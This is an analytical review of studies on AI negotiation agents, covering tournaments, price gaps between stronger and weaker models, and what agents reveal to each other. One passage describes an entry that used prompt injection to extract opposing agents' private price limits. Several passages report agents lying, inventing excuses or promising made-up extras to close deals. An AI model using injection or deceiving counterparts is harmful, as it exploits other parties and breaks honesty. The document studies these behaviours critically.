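Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, although their terms tended to be slightly worse. For an agent that closes 68 percent of its chair negotiations, 50 more points of warmth would raise the rate to about 78 percent. The researchers rounded the coefficient heavily, so the new rate could be anywhere from 73 to 82 percent.

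Dominance improved the terms in only two of the four cases. The main analysis found no clear effect of dominance on the deal rate in any of them, though a supplementary check linked it to fewer deals over the used table. Overall, impasses were associated more with coldness than with dominance.

Warm agents also created more total value in the two contract cases, nearly all because they reached deals more often. Employment contracts were worth about 4,300 points to the two sides combined, and typically varied by only about 90 points between deals. Failed talks left the two sides with a combined 1,000 points. The researchers attribute the large differences in value created to some agents' skill at finding trades, but their figures suggest that the differences came mainly from how often an agent reached a deal.

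The counterparts' ratings followed the same pattern. In the chair case, they averaged about 5.7 after a deal and, based on the overall average of 4.96, roughly 3.4 after an impasse. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, 50 more points of warmth raised the rating by about 0.01.

These effects are real but small. Warmth and dominance together explain 1 percent or less of the variation in what an agent earned from a single negotiation, so they matter mainly to a firm that negotiates hundreds of times. Warmth was also not randomly assigned. One entrant's whole prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible", which scored zero for warmth. Its failures therefore count as evidence against coldness, even though the prompt told the agent to negotiate badly.

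### How a hard bargainer loses

An agent's average score in the chair case is its deal rate multiplied by its average gain per deal. Suppose a ruthless agent takes $60 of the $80 surplus in each deal but reaches a deal only 40 percent of the time, for an average of $24. A friendlier agent that takes $36 per deal and reaches a deal 80 percent of the time averages $28.80. The ruthless agent would need a deal rate of 48 percent to match that. Counterparts average $8 against the ruthless agent and $35.20 against the friendlier one.

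An entry called The Art of the Deal scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its designer had prompted it to use ruthless tactics, including lies. In one negotiation, a buyer eventually offered it $120 for the chair, as much as the buyer would have paid in the shop. The agent called the offer laughable and held out for $140. The buyer walked away, which left the agent with the shop's offer of $40. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value.

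Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions were to build rapport above all, but also to open with extreme offers and use whatever it learned about the other side. It did well at reaching deals, gaining value for itself and making a good impression on its counterparts.

Hard bargaining can succeed in other settings. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people, language models and custom-built statistical agents in a bargaining game with several players. The statistical agents gained the most, even though the others often rejected their aggressive proposals. The results may differ because a rejection does less harm when there are other partners or later rounds to fall back on, while an agent in the MIT tournament that drove its counterpart away had no second chance.

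Michelle Vaccaro compares the success of warm agents to Axelrod's finding that "nice" strategies did well, but the mechanism is different. Axelrod's players met repeatedly and could punish selfishness in later rounds, while the MIT agents met once in each role and could only refuse to deal.

### Tactics specific to machines

The overall winner, NegoMate, came first in points earned, second in its counterparts' ratings and third in value created. Its prompt made it reason in writing before negotiating and hide this reasoning from the other side. The agent ranked its goals by importance, assessed each issue, guessed the other side's priorities, and set a target and a walk-away price.

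Textbooks recommend the same preparation to people, who rarely have time to do all of it. NegoMate could do all of it in each of its 392 negotiations per case. Many newer models reason before they answer without any special prompt, so this technique alone should no longer give a firm much of an advantage.

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, tried to make opposing agents disclose their private bargaining positions through *prompt injection*, which means sending text that an AI system mistakes for an instruction it should follow. In one published negotiation, a buyer's agent revealed that it would pay at most $120, and Inject+Voss sold it the chair for exactly that price, taking the entire surplus.

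The agent finished second in value claimed but in the bottom 12 percent for the impression it left on counterparts, which ruined its overall standing because the organisers ranked entrants on both. A firm that cares only about price might still be tempted to use such an agent. Vaccaro and colleagues call for tools to defend against these attacks. They did not test machine tactics systematically, so the success of one or two entries doesn't show how well such tactics work in general.

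### PieArena and the business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the underlying model, which the MIT tournament had held constant. The team, based mainly at Yale, started with 326 models and kept 13. To qualify, a model had to walk away reliably when no deal could suit both sides, and to complete a job-offer negotiation without accepting less than its fallback. The test cases came from a business-school negotiation course and included haggling over property, job offers with several terms, and a licence whose payments depended on regulatory approval. Each side had private information and six rounds to reach a deal.

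The researchers first had copies of the same model negotiate with each other, to measure how much of the possible surplus they captured. For comparison, 23 pairs of MBA students captured 87.4 percent on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 captured 96 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4 percent, both significantly less than the students.

The researchers then added software that made each agent track what both sides seemed to want and plan its next move. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3 percent and GPT-5 to 97 percent. With this software, no model did significantly worse than the students. A weak result may therefore reflect the software around a model as much as the model itself.

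Different models also negotiated against each other. To rank them, the researchers estimated a skill θ for each model from the difference between the two sides' shares of the surplus:

expected difference = g(θ₁ − θ₂ + first-speaker effect + role effect),

where g is an S-shaped function. The two added terms prevent a model from ranking highly just because it spoke first or had the easier role. The MIT tournament balanced roles by having every agent play both.

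Students also negotiated with AI agents, in 89 sessions over a property price and 55 over a job offer. They had taken a semester of negotiation classes, and before the job-offer exercise they were taught how to handle that type of case. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matched or outperformed them. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the result probably understates what current models can do. But the students were completing coursework, and people bargaining for their own salaries might try harder.

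The same researchers found serious problems with honesty. They measured lie rates of about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models had rates in single digits or the low teens. The models also differed in how accurately they calculated and how well they followed instructions. A ranking by deal value alone would not show these differences. The researchers consider frontier models clever enough for high-stakes negotiations but not yet robust or trustworthy enough. A firm may be liable for false statements that helped its agent get a good price.

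### From the tournament to firms

How much warmth helps an agent depends on how often negotiations fail. Warm agents won by avoiding impasses, and roughly a third of the final negotiations in the MIT tournament ended in one. Other AI negotiations fail much less often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time, and more than 92 percent of PieArena's sessions with students ended in a deal. When nearly every negotiation succeeds, warmth can prevent few impasses, and the slightly worse terms that warm agents get could outweigh the benefit.

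GPT-4o-mini's weakness may have caused some of the impasses, and its agents made obvious mistakes when they did agree. One buyer paid Therapist 2.0 $126 for the chair although it could have bought one for $120. Another responded to a seller's opening price of $100 by asking for a price closer to $120. The researchers chose the model because it followed prompts closely and cost about $0.39 per thousand chair negotiations, compared with $4.89 for the larger GPT-4o.

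Using one model for every entry made it easier to trace differences in results to the prompts. But it also means that all 197 finalists shared the same underlying tendencies, so the finding that agents walk away from rude counterparts could be partly specific to GPT-4o-mini. Telling a model to disregard prior knowledge of negotiation does not remove tendencies it learned in training, and the published transcripts contain many offers to meet in the middle. A single-model tournament also cannot measure price gaps between strong and weak models.

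The balance of power could also change the result. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however it is treated. This is plausible for people, but language models may respond to leverage differently. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators. The people adapted to the situation, while the models gravitated to the extremes of the zone of possible agreement regardless of their leverage.

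Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that one-off negotiations leave out reputation and reciprocity. They suggest warmth might become more valuable as trust builds, or agents might do better by shifting between warmth and dominance over a series of deals. A supplier that deals with the same buyer every month could also learn to recognise an extraction attempt, or learn that a friendly agent always concedes in the end.

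Nobody had to honour the deals either, so agents could promise things they would never have to deliver, which could help close a deal. Therapist 2.0 closed its $126 sale by promising a free cushion that it had made up. Another entrant's prompt encouraged its agent to offer to build the other side a website for free. A firm would have to deliver the cushion or break a contract, so it would need to limit what its agent can promise as well as what it can pay.

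Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, the average prompt became less warm and more dominant after they saw how their agents had done. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change. Firms that revise their agents after comparing results with rivals could do the same, and more of their negotiations would then fail if their counterparts behaved like the agents in the tournament.

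## Project Deal and Project Swap, markets with stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that, unlike the MIT tournament, used more than one model and involved real goods. For one week in December 2025, agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

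### One office, four markets

Each employee spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a prompt for that person's agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The market ran in Slack, an office messaging service. Agents took turns in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal, and never consulted the employees they represented.

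Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four versions counted, and it was an all-Opus one. Participants learned which version counted and how the versions differed after answering a survey about all four.

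In the version that counted, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. They haggled in ordinary sentences, with no fixed format for offers. One agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had, and another invented a house move to explain a late reply. Still, 46 percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

In the two mixed markets, Opus users made about two more deals each than Haiku users, a large difference given that the average across all four markets was between five and six deals per person. Opus agents may have caused part of this gap by taking the best offers before Haiku agents could. Anthropic ran no market in which everyone had Haiku, so its figures don't show how many deals Haiku agents missed through their own failures and how many they lost to better rivals.

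Opus also got better prices. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. The median price was $12, but a few expensive items raised the mean to $20.05. The gaps are about 13 and 12 percent of the mean, which is the fairer comparison for an average effect. Anthropic warns that the agents chose their own deals, so part of the advantage may come from finding more eager partners rather than haggling better. The sale of a lab-grown ruby shows how both can contribute. Opus asked $60, attracted several interested buyers and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

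When an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same goods, so much of it probably comes from differences in what the pairs traded.

### A gap that the losers did not see

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction with the deals did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

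Anthropic did not test why people missed the gap, but the set-up suggests some reasons. Used goods have no list price to compare with. The sums were also small. At roughly $2.50 a deal, a person with the average number of deals would lose about $14 in total. The survey showed everyone their results from all four markets, but different items had changed hands in each. People probably also cared more about getting something they wanted than about a few dollars. They didn't know that the agents had run on different models, so they had no reason to look for a pattern.

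The survey was also too small to show that people felt no difference. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the Opus results for the preference to be statistically significant. The fairness averages may also hide complaints, because the ends of the scale stand for unfairness to opposite parties, and complaints in both directions could cancel out to an average near 4.

A gap that people barely notice is still a problem, because someone who does not know their agent is weak has no reason to replace it.

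### Asking prices and tone of voice

Some employees wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told them to negotiate hard and open with low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which instructions were aggressive. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was only about $1 and not significant.

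The table compares the effect of a better model with the effect of aggressive instructions. The bracketed ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals derived from Anthropic's p-values.

| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | +7 points (0 to +14) | +5 points (−8 to +18) |
| Price as seller | +$2.68 (+$0.30 to +$5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.80 to +$2.70) |
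| Price as buyer | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to +$4.50) |

Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The central estimates for prices fit that conclusion, but the uncertainty ranges for the effect of instructions are wide. The experiment could easily have missed a saving of $3 an item from aggressive instructions, which is more than Opus saved buyers on average. The employees also chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have differed from the rest in other ways.

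The result is consistent with MIT Sloan's report that warm agents succeeded in the tournament. That effect was small, and the tournament had far more data with which to detect it than Project Deal, whose four markets produced 782 deals. The tournament's entrants also wrote whole strategies, whereas the employees in Project Deal mentioned a preference in a short interview. Anthropic cites Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

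Project Deal nevertheless suggests that an objective is easier to change than a disposition. An asking price is part of the objective, and higher asking prices did go with higher sale prices. An instruction to bargain hard is an attempt to override the model's disposition, and it had no clear effect on the outcome. The agents could certainly follow instructions about style. One employee asked for the manner of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept it up throughout. In the same voice, it offered $55 for a folding bicycle that another Opus agent had listed at around $75, and then accepted a proposal to split the difference at $65. The cowboy act did not stop it from meeting in the middle. (In another version of the market, a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.)

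Changing the figures in the prompt may therefore do more to get a better price than telling the agent to be tough, though a seller that asks for too much will lose sales.

### Good traders with poor information

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) reports a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. The researchers also had each person rank ten books and compared that ranking with the agent's to see how well the agents understood their owners.

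A typical agent's ranking of the ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, and guessing would have got about half right. Anthropic calls the agents' result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is still a weak basis for a trade, because an agent choosing between two of those books would pick the one its owner ranked lower almost four times in ten.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants. This failure occurs before bargaining starts, when a person's interests are turned into the agent's objective. The duplicate snowboard in Project Deal was probably the same kind of mistake, since the agent had information that its owner liked snowboards but not that he already had that one. A stronger negotiator does not help with this, and may only be more successful at getting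 the wrong book. Longer interviews or access to a person's past purchases would probably help more, but the agent would then hold more private information that it could leak.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This tested instructions better than Project Deal did, because the researchers set the instructions themselves and could repeat each market often enough to average out luck. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Instructions may still have mattered somewhat, and the result comes from the same developer, with its own employees as participants.

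### What a weak agent costs a shopper or a shop

A year before Project Swap, researchers outside Anthropic had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Qwen family bargain over electronics, vehicles and property (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *The Automated but Risky Game*). Both sides knew an item's real retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost, where the right outcome was no deal.

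To measure how much weaker agents lose, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared 39 cases that every pairing had completed. When R1 bargained with itself, the buyer got about 6 percent off the retail price. Weak buyers facing R1 paid 1 to 2 percent more than R1 had paid. Weak sellers facing R1 took in 7 to 14 percent less, an average of 9.5 percent.

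Zhu and colleagues describe the second figure as a loss of earnings, but it measures the payments sellers receive, not their profit. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 9.5 percent lower payment cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50, or by almost half. The average payment in these cases was over $1.4 million, so the percentages mainly reflect sales of expensive property rather than electronics.

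The choice of seller's agent affected prices more than the choice of buyer's agent. With GPT-3.5 buying, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, but with GPT-3.5 selling, it varied by only 2.6 points depending on which model was buying. The published retail price may explain this. A buyer's agent that pays the retail price loses only the modest discount a better agent would have got, whereas a seller's agent can concede its whole margin. In Project Deal, where the goods had no retail price, a weak agent cost buyers and sellers about the same.

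Some agents agreed to deals outside their limits. The smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted prices above its budget in 11.8 percent of cases and sold below cost in 7.9 percent. Stronger models did so less often, but better negotiators did not always stay within their limits more reliably. OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator overall, exceeded its budget in 2.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

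A larger budget could also lead a buyer to pay more. Some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. More commonly, agents accepted the first price within the budget, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. Average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller at the high end of the budget range than at the low end. A user who gives an agent access to a full bank account might therefore pay more than one who sets a tight limit.

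Other negotiations deadlocked, reaching the 30-round limit with neither a deal nor a refusal. Typically, a weak buyer agent with a low budget kept asking for a discount after the seller stated its lowest price. This wasted computing time and left the user waiting.

A few lines of code can block any purchase above the budget, and a lower limit on rounds can end a deadlock sooner. But neither fix makes a weak agent better at bargaining within its limits, and the price gap comes from that bargaining.

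### Newer models still bargain differently

GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models were already weak when Zhu and colleagues tested them, so part of the gap could have been temporary. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues checked this in *The Illusion of Rationality* (December 2025) with six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one game, the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself.

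Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents both as buyer and as seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well at selling and badly at buying. GPT-4.1 mini earned little in either role, even though it scores close to the larger GPT-4.1 on general tests of ability, so a customer who picks an agent by those scores could end up with a poor negotiator. Gemini also did best in two other games, one about dividing a sum and one about exchanging resources. These differences suggest that better reasoning does not lead all models to the same sensible strategy. With only twenty games per pairing, however, the order of the models in the middle could easily be due to chance.

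The opening offer may explain part of these differences. In 100 games between copies of the same model, the correlation between the first offer and the final price was 0.91 for Gemini and 0.78 for Claude. Ríos and colleagues interpret this as *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. The correlation probably overstates the effect, because the researchers expressed both prices as fractions of the same zone of possible agreement. This zone changed from game to game, so even constant prices would have appeared correlated. But anchoring would fit the ruby sale, where the model that asked for more got more, and would help explain why asking prices appeared to matter more than tone in Project Deal.

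Opening offers often had little to do with what the item had cost the seller. Models tended to open at 50 or another multiple of five. An opponent that knew which model it faced might be able to predict its first offer and prepare for it.

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a later, larger comparison, in which Yale researchers tested five leading models. The university describes the results as some of the clearest answers yet about which model comes out ahead. The notice, from December 2026, names neither the models nor the winner. It does not mention PieArena, also from Yale, so the two may or may not be connected. Because the size of the differences is not yet known, the announcement is not evidence that the gap between current models is wider or narrower than it was between those of 2025.

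### From unequal agents to unequal people

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, lists worsening inequality among the risks of an economy in which agents trade with each other. Zhu and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the price gaps they found. They imagine consumers with small models on their phones negotiating with merchants who have large models in the cloud.

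The experiments support this argument's claim that a weaker agent tends to cost its owner money. Inequality will widen only if the people with weaker agents are mostly those who already have less, and none of the experiments tested that. Anthropic, for example, assigned Haiku at random. Anthropic's estimates are also imprecise, since the true gap for sellers could be 30 cents an item or $5. They come from volunteers trading among colleagues, in a market the company says it did not make especially competitive or adversarial. Businesses bargaining with strangers may exploit a weak agent more thoroughly.

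Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using a strong agent. In the MIT tournament, a negotiation over the chair with the larger GPT-4o would have cost about half a cent. Models that reason at length cost more, but even a few dollars is little compared with $600, which is 2 percent of the price of a $30,000 car. Small improvements can also help. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, replacing the smaller Qwen model with one twice its size cut the buyer's loss from about 2 percent to 1 percent. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, the strong model in that comparison.

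Most people could therefore afford a good agent for an important purchase, if they knew they needed one. This makes the survey in Project Deal more worrying than its price gaps, because the people with the weaker model could not tell that they were at a disadvantage. Cheaper models will not close the gap by themselves if merchants upgrade as fast as their customers. A merchant that negotiates thousands of times a month can also test different prompts and keep the most profitable one, which a household that buys a car every ten years cannot do.

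Competition between sellers protects weak buyers better. In the office-chair example, a weak agent facing a single supplier might pay $95. If another supplier offers the same chair at $70, even an agent that cannot haggle will pay no more than $70 if it compares prices. The experiments mostly left out this protection. Buyers in *The Automated but Risky Game* had only one seller, and the goods in Project Deal were mostly one-off used items.

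For standard goods with several sellers, these results probably exaggerate how much people would lose by using a weak agent, because buyers can compare prices. That protection lasts only as long as the sellers' agents compete with each other. The results are a better guide to rents, salaries, used cars and supplier contracts, where each deal is different and comparison is difficult. These are also some of the largest transactions that most people and small firms make, so a loss of a few percent would matter.

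## What agents should reveal to each other in simulated markets

The agents in Project Swap underperformed because they had too little information about their own principals. Agents can also lack information about each other, because each side hides its reservation value.

### What secrecy costs

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out any guarantee of efficient trade between one buyer and one seller of a single good under certain conditions. Each party knows its own reservation value but has only probabilities for the other's. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere in ranges that overlap, so the parties cannot be sure in advance that a profitable trade exists. Either may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. The result holds even if a trusted third party runs the procedure.

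The obstacle is that making honesty worthwhile costs money. In the office chair example, the supplier's floor is $60 and the retailer's limit is $100. A procedure could charge the retailer $60 and pay the supplier $100. Neither could then get a better price by lying, because each price depends only on what the other side reports. But the supplier receives $40 more than the retailer pays, and somebody has to cover the difference. The theorem shows that every procedure that never misses a worthwhile sale runs short of money on average.

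A standard example shows how much the parties lose without that outside money. The buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a sealed-bid procedure that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in 1983, the buyer submits a bid and the seller submits an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the two.

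Suppose the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4. The ask is then equally likely to fall anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12, so a bid b in that range succeeds with probability (3/2)(b − 1/4), and the average price in a sale is (3b + 1/4)/4. The buyer's expected gain is

(3/2)(b − 1/4) × (v − (3b + 1/4)/4),

which is largest at b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same calculation for the seller leads back to an ask of 2c/3 + 1/4. Neither side can gain by changing its rule alone, so the two rules form an equilibrium. The bid reaches the ask only if

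v − c ≥ 1/4.

If values and costs can range from $0 to $100, a buyer who values the good at $60 bids $48.33, and a seller whose cost is $40 asks $51.67. The bid is below the ask, so the sale fails and they lose a $20 surplus. Overall, 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still capture about 84 percent of the possible surplus. No other procedure does better on average in this example.

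Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, studied a wider family of such auctions, in which the price can lie closer to the bid or to the ask. They proved that many equilibria exist for a class of beliefs traders might hold, and that for almost all of these beliefs the equilibria are inefficient. Agents from different developers could therefore lose even more sales by each following a sensible rule from a different equilibrium.

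### More information and fewer sales

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether full disclosure would prevent the loss that secrecy may cause, using ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. They varied what each agent's prompt revealed about the others, but kept the market, the rules and the instruction to maximise its own gain the same. Each agent received only its own values, its own values and a coarse signal about the others, or its own values and the others' exact values.

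One of the markets was an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each trading at most one unit. Each trader submitted one price, and all did so at the same time. The auction then paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, until a bid fell short of its ask. The coarse signal ranked the buyers by value and the sellers by cost but didn't include the amounts.

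In another market, two agents exchanged goods over up to eight messages. Each could see what the other owned, and the coarse signal showed which good the other preferred. The table gives the share of the maximum surplus that copies of the same model achieved.

| Market | Model | Coarse signal | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
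| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Exchange of goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Revealing exact values reduced the surplus in the auction for nine of the ten models. The agents' prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and the agents would have captured over 99 percent of the possible surplus if every profitable pair had traded. Some of these pairs didn't trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked.

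Suppose a buyer values a good at $90 and the seller's cost is $40. If neither knows the other's figure, each can make a sale more likely by naming a price close to its own limit. If they can see each other's figures, the seller may ask for $75 and the buyer may offer only $55. Both would profit from any price in between, but each can submit only one price, so there is no sale. Revealing exact values removes the uncertainty that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes, but the agents still have to choose compatible prices without talking.

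The prices fit this explanation. With exact values, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in every model but one. The losses were concentrated in markets where even the least valuable efficient trade had a large surplus, which left a lot to bargain over. Where that surplus was small, exact values helped several models complete more trades.

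This auction is a harsh test of disclosure because its agents, unlike most negotiators, can't make another offer. The researchers used only 30 auction markets and asked for low reasoning effort in all the main runs. An agent that thought for longer might foresee that the other side would also demand more. But the problem also arose between different models, with all six pairings of four of the models losing between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points.

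### When exact values help

Even when agents can talk, one that knows the other's exact values may use them to gain more for itself while reducing the total gain. Suppose A has two apples and a pear, and B has one apple and two pears. An apple is worth $45 to A and $95 to B, while a pear is worth $55 to A and $5 to B. Swapping two apples for two pears gains A $20 and B $180, or $200 in total. If A offers only one apple for the two pears, A gains $65 and B gains $85. B is still better off than with no deal, but the total gain falls to $150.

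To make the efficient swap, each agent only needs to know which fruit the other prefers. If A knows B's exact values, it also knows how much it can demand before B would refuse. In one published set of conversations, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 swapped one unit for one when they knew nothing about each other, capturing 50 percent of the possible surplus. They swapped two for two when they knew only which fruit the other preferred, capturing 100 percent, and one for two when they knew exact values, capturing 75 percent.

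That was a selected example, and on average Sonnet 5 did better with exact values. The table shows that the models that lost were already close to the maximum with the coarse signal, while those that gained had been missing many good trades. When the researchers increased the number of goods to ten, exact values improved the result for nine models and barely changed it for the other. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent. With so many possible exchanges, good ones are hard enough to find that the benefit of detailed information outweighs the harm from the tougher demands it provokes.

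In bargaining over the price of a single good, the coarse signal only confirmed that a profitable price existed. Exact values raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93.3 percent in four-message negotiations, but made the deals much less equal. The average Nash product of completed deals, used to score balance from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A score of 0.84 corresponds to a split of about 70 to 30, and 0.24 to about 94 to 6.

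Much of this advantage went to the agent that opened. With two messages, the opening agent makes one offer and the other can only accept or refuse, so an opener that knows the other's limit can demand nearly everything. Longer conversations produced more equal deals for most models. At six messages, knowing exact values improved the combined score for agreement and balance in seven of the ten models.

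Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator, a third copy of the model instructed to maximise the total gain. The mediator proposed an exchange, and each agent privately accepted or refused it. The total gain was close to the maximum when the mediator had exact values, whereas the same models negotiating directly did better with the coarse signal than with exact values. A mediator can use the exact figures to find a good deal without exposing either side to tougher demands from the other.

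But the researchers gave the mediator the parties' true values. In commerce, it would have to ask the parties for those values, and they would again have a reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to mediators too.

### What agents give away or make up

Agents also reveal information that nobody told them to disclose. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI buyer discuss headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. Some buyers received a description of a customer (such as a consultant who travels often) but no budget. Others received a budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. Another agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

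Each extra dollar in the customer's intended limit raised the estimate by about a dollar with the descriptions, but by only 21 cents with the secret budgets. Removing the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts hardly helped, because the agent's questions and its reactions to prices still revealed what kind of customer it was shopping for. Telling the agent to keep quiet about the budget can't hide this. Alavi and Nozari instead suggest changing the system, such as by adding an intermediary that makes the customer anonymous, though this would make the service less personal.

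The researchers assigned each description its spending limit, so the experiment shows that one model can infer the stereotype another was acting out, but a real consultant might be broke or stingy. The agents with secret budgets had no customer description, so part of the difference may reflect how little they had to express.

Deliberate statements can be less reliable than these clues. In one of the bargaining transcripts from Erdogan and colleagues, a seller with a cost of $22.40 refused $25, falsely claiming that this was below its cost. The buyer, whose limit was $26.60, concluded that the cost was probably somewhat above $25 and raised its offer to $26. The seller made the same false claim and refused again, so both got nothing. The researchers could give agents verified values, but an agent in an open market mostly has to judge whether the other side is telling the truth.

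### Taking the first offer

Hiding how much it values a purchase protects a buyer only if it also compares offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search, question businesses' agents and pay for an order one of them had proposed. At first it did not know which businesses could meet the request or at what price, and the businesses did not know the customer's budget or preferences. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

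A customer's gain from an order was

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the items. A cheap meal at a restaurant without the required parking therefore counts as a pure loss. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum total gain. Talking to the businesses evidently helped them find out prices and amenities.

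Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but that didn't improve its results.

One likely reason is that the agents rarely waited for a better offer. They chose the first proposal in 60 to 100 percent of cases, and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest advantage, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, was 4.5-fold (60 percent against 13.3 percent). Businesses serving such customers would gain more from replying faster than from lowering prices.

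Accepting the first offer saves time and loses nothing when the offers are equally good. It harms the customer when a poor match answers first, which becomes more likely as an agent contacts more businesses. A marketplace could reduce this harm by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together, or a user could require the agent to get three quotes before paying.

Those models are at least a year old, and the closest studies with newer ones test the order of a list instead of the order in which offers arrive. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels and repeated every choice with the order reversed. Five small models picked the first hotel in 88 to 100 percent of cases. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 responded mainly to price and quality, though they differed in how much they would pay for quality. On the same choices, GPT-5.4 spent an average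 of $247 a night and the small Phi-4 Mini spent $393.

These results do not show that first-proposal bias has gone, because a model that compares the options in a finished list well may still choose before the list is complete. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much more a seller can charge by adding a given marketing cue, also still found the simpler bias, a strong preference for whatever came first.

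### Sellers that manipulate buyers' agents

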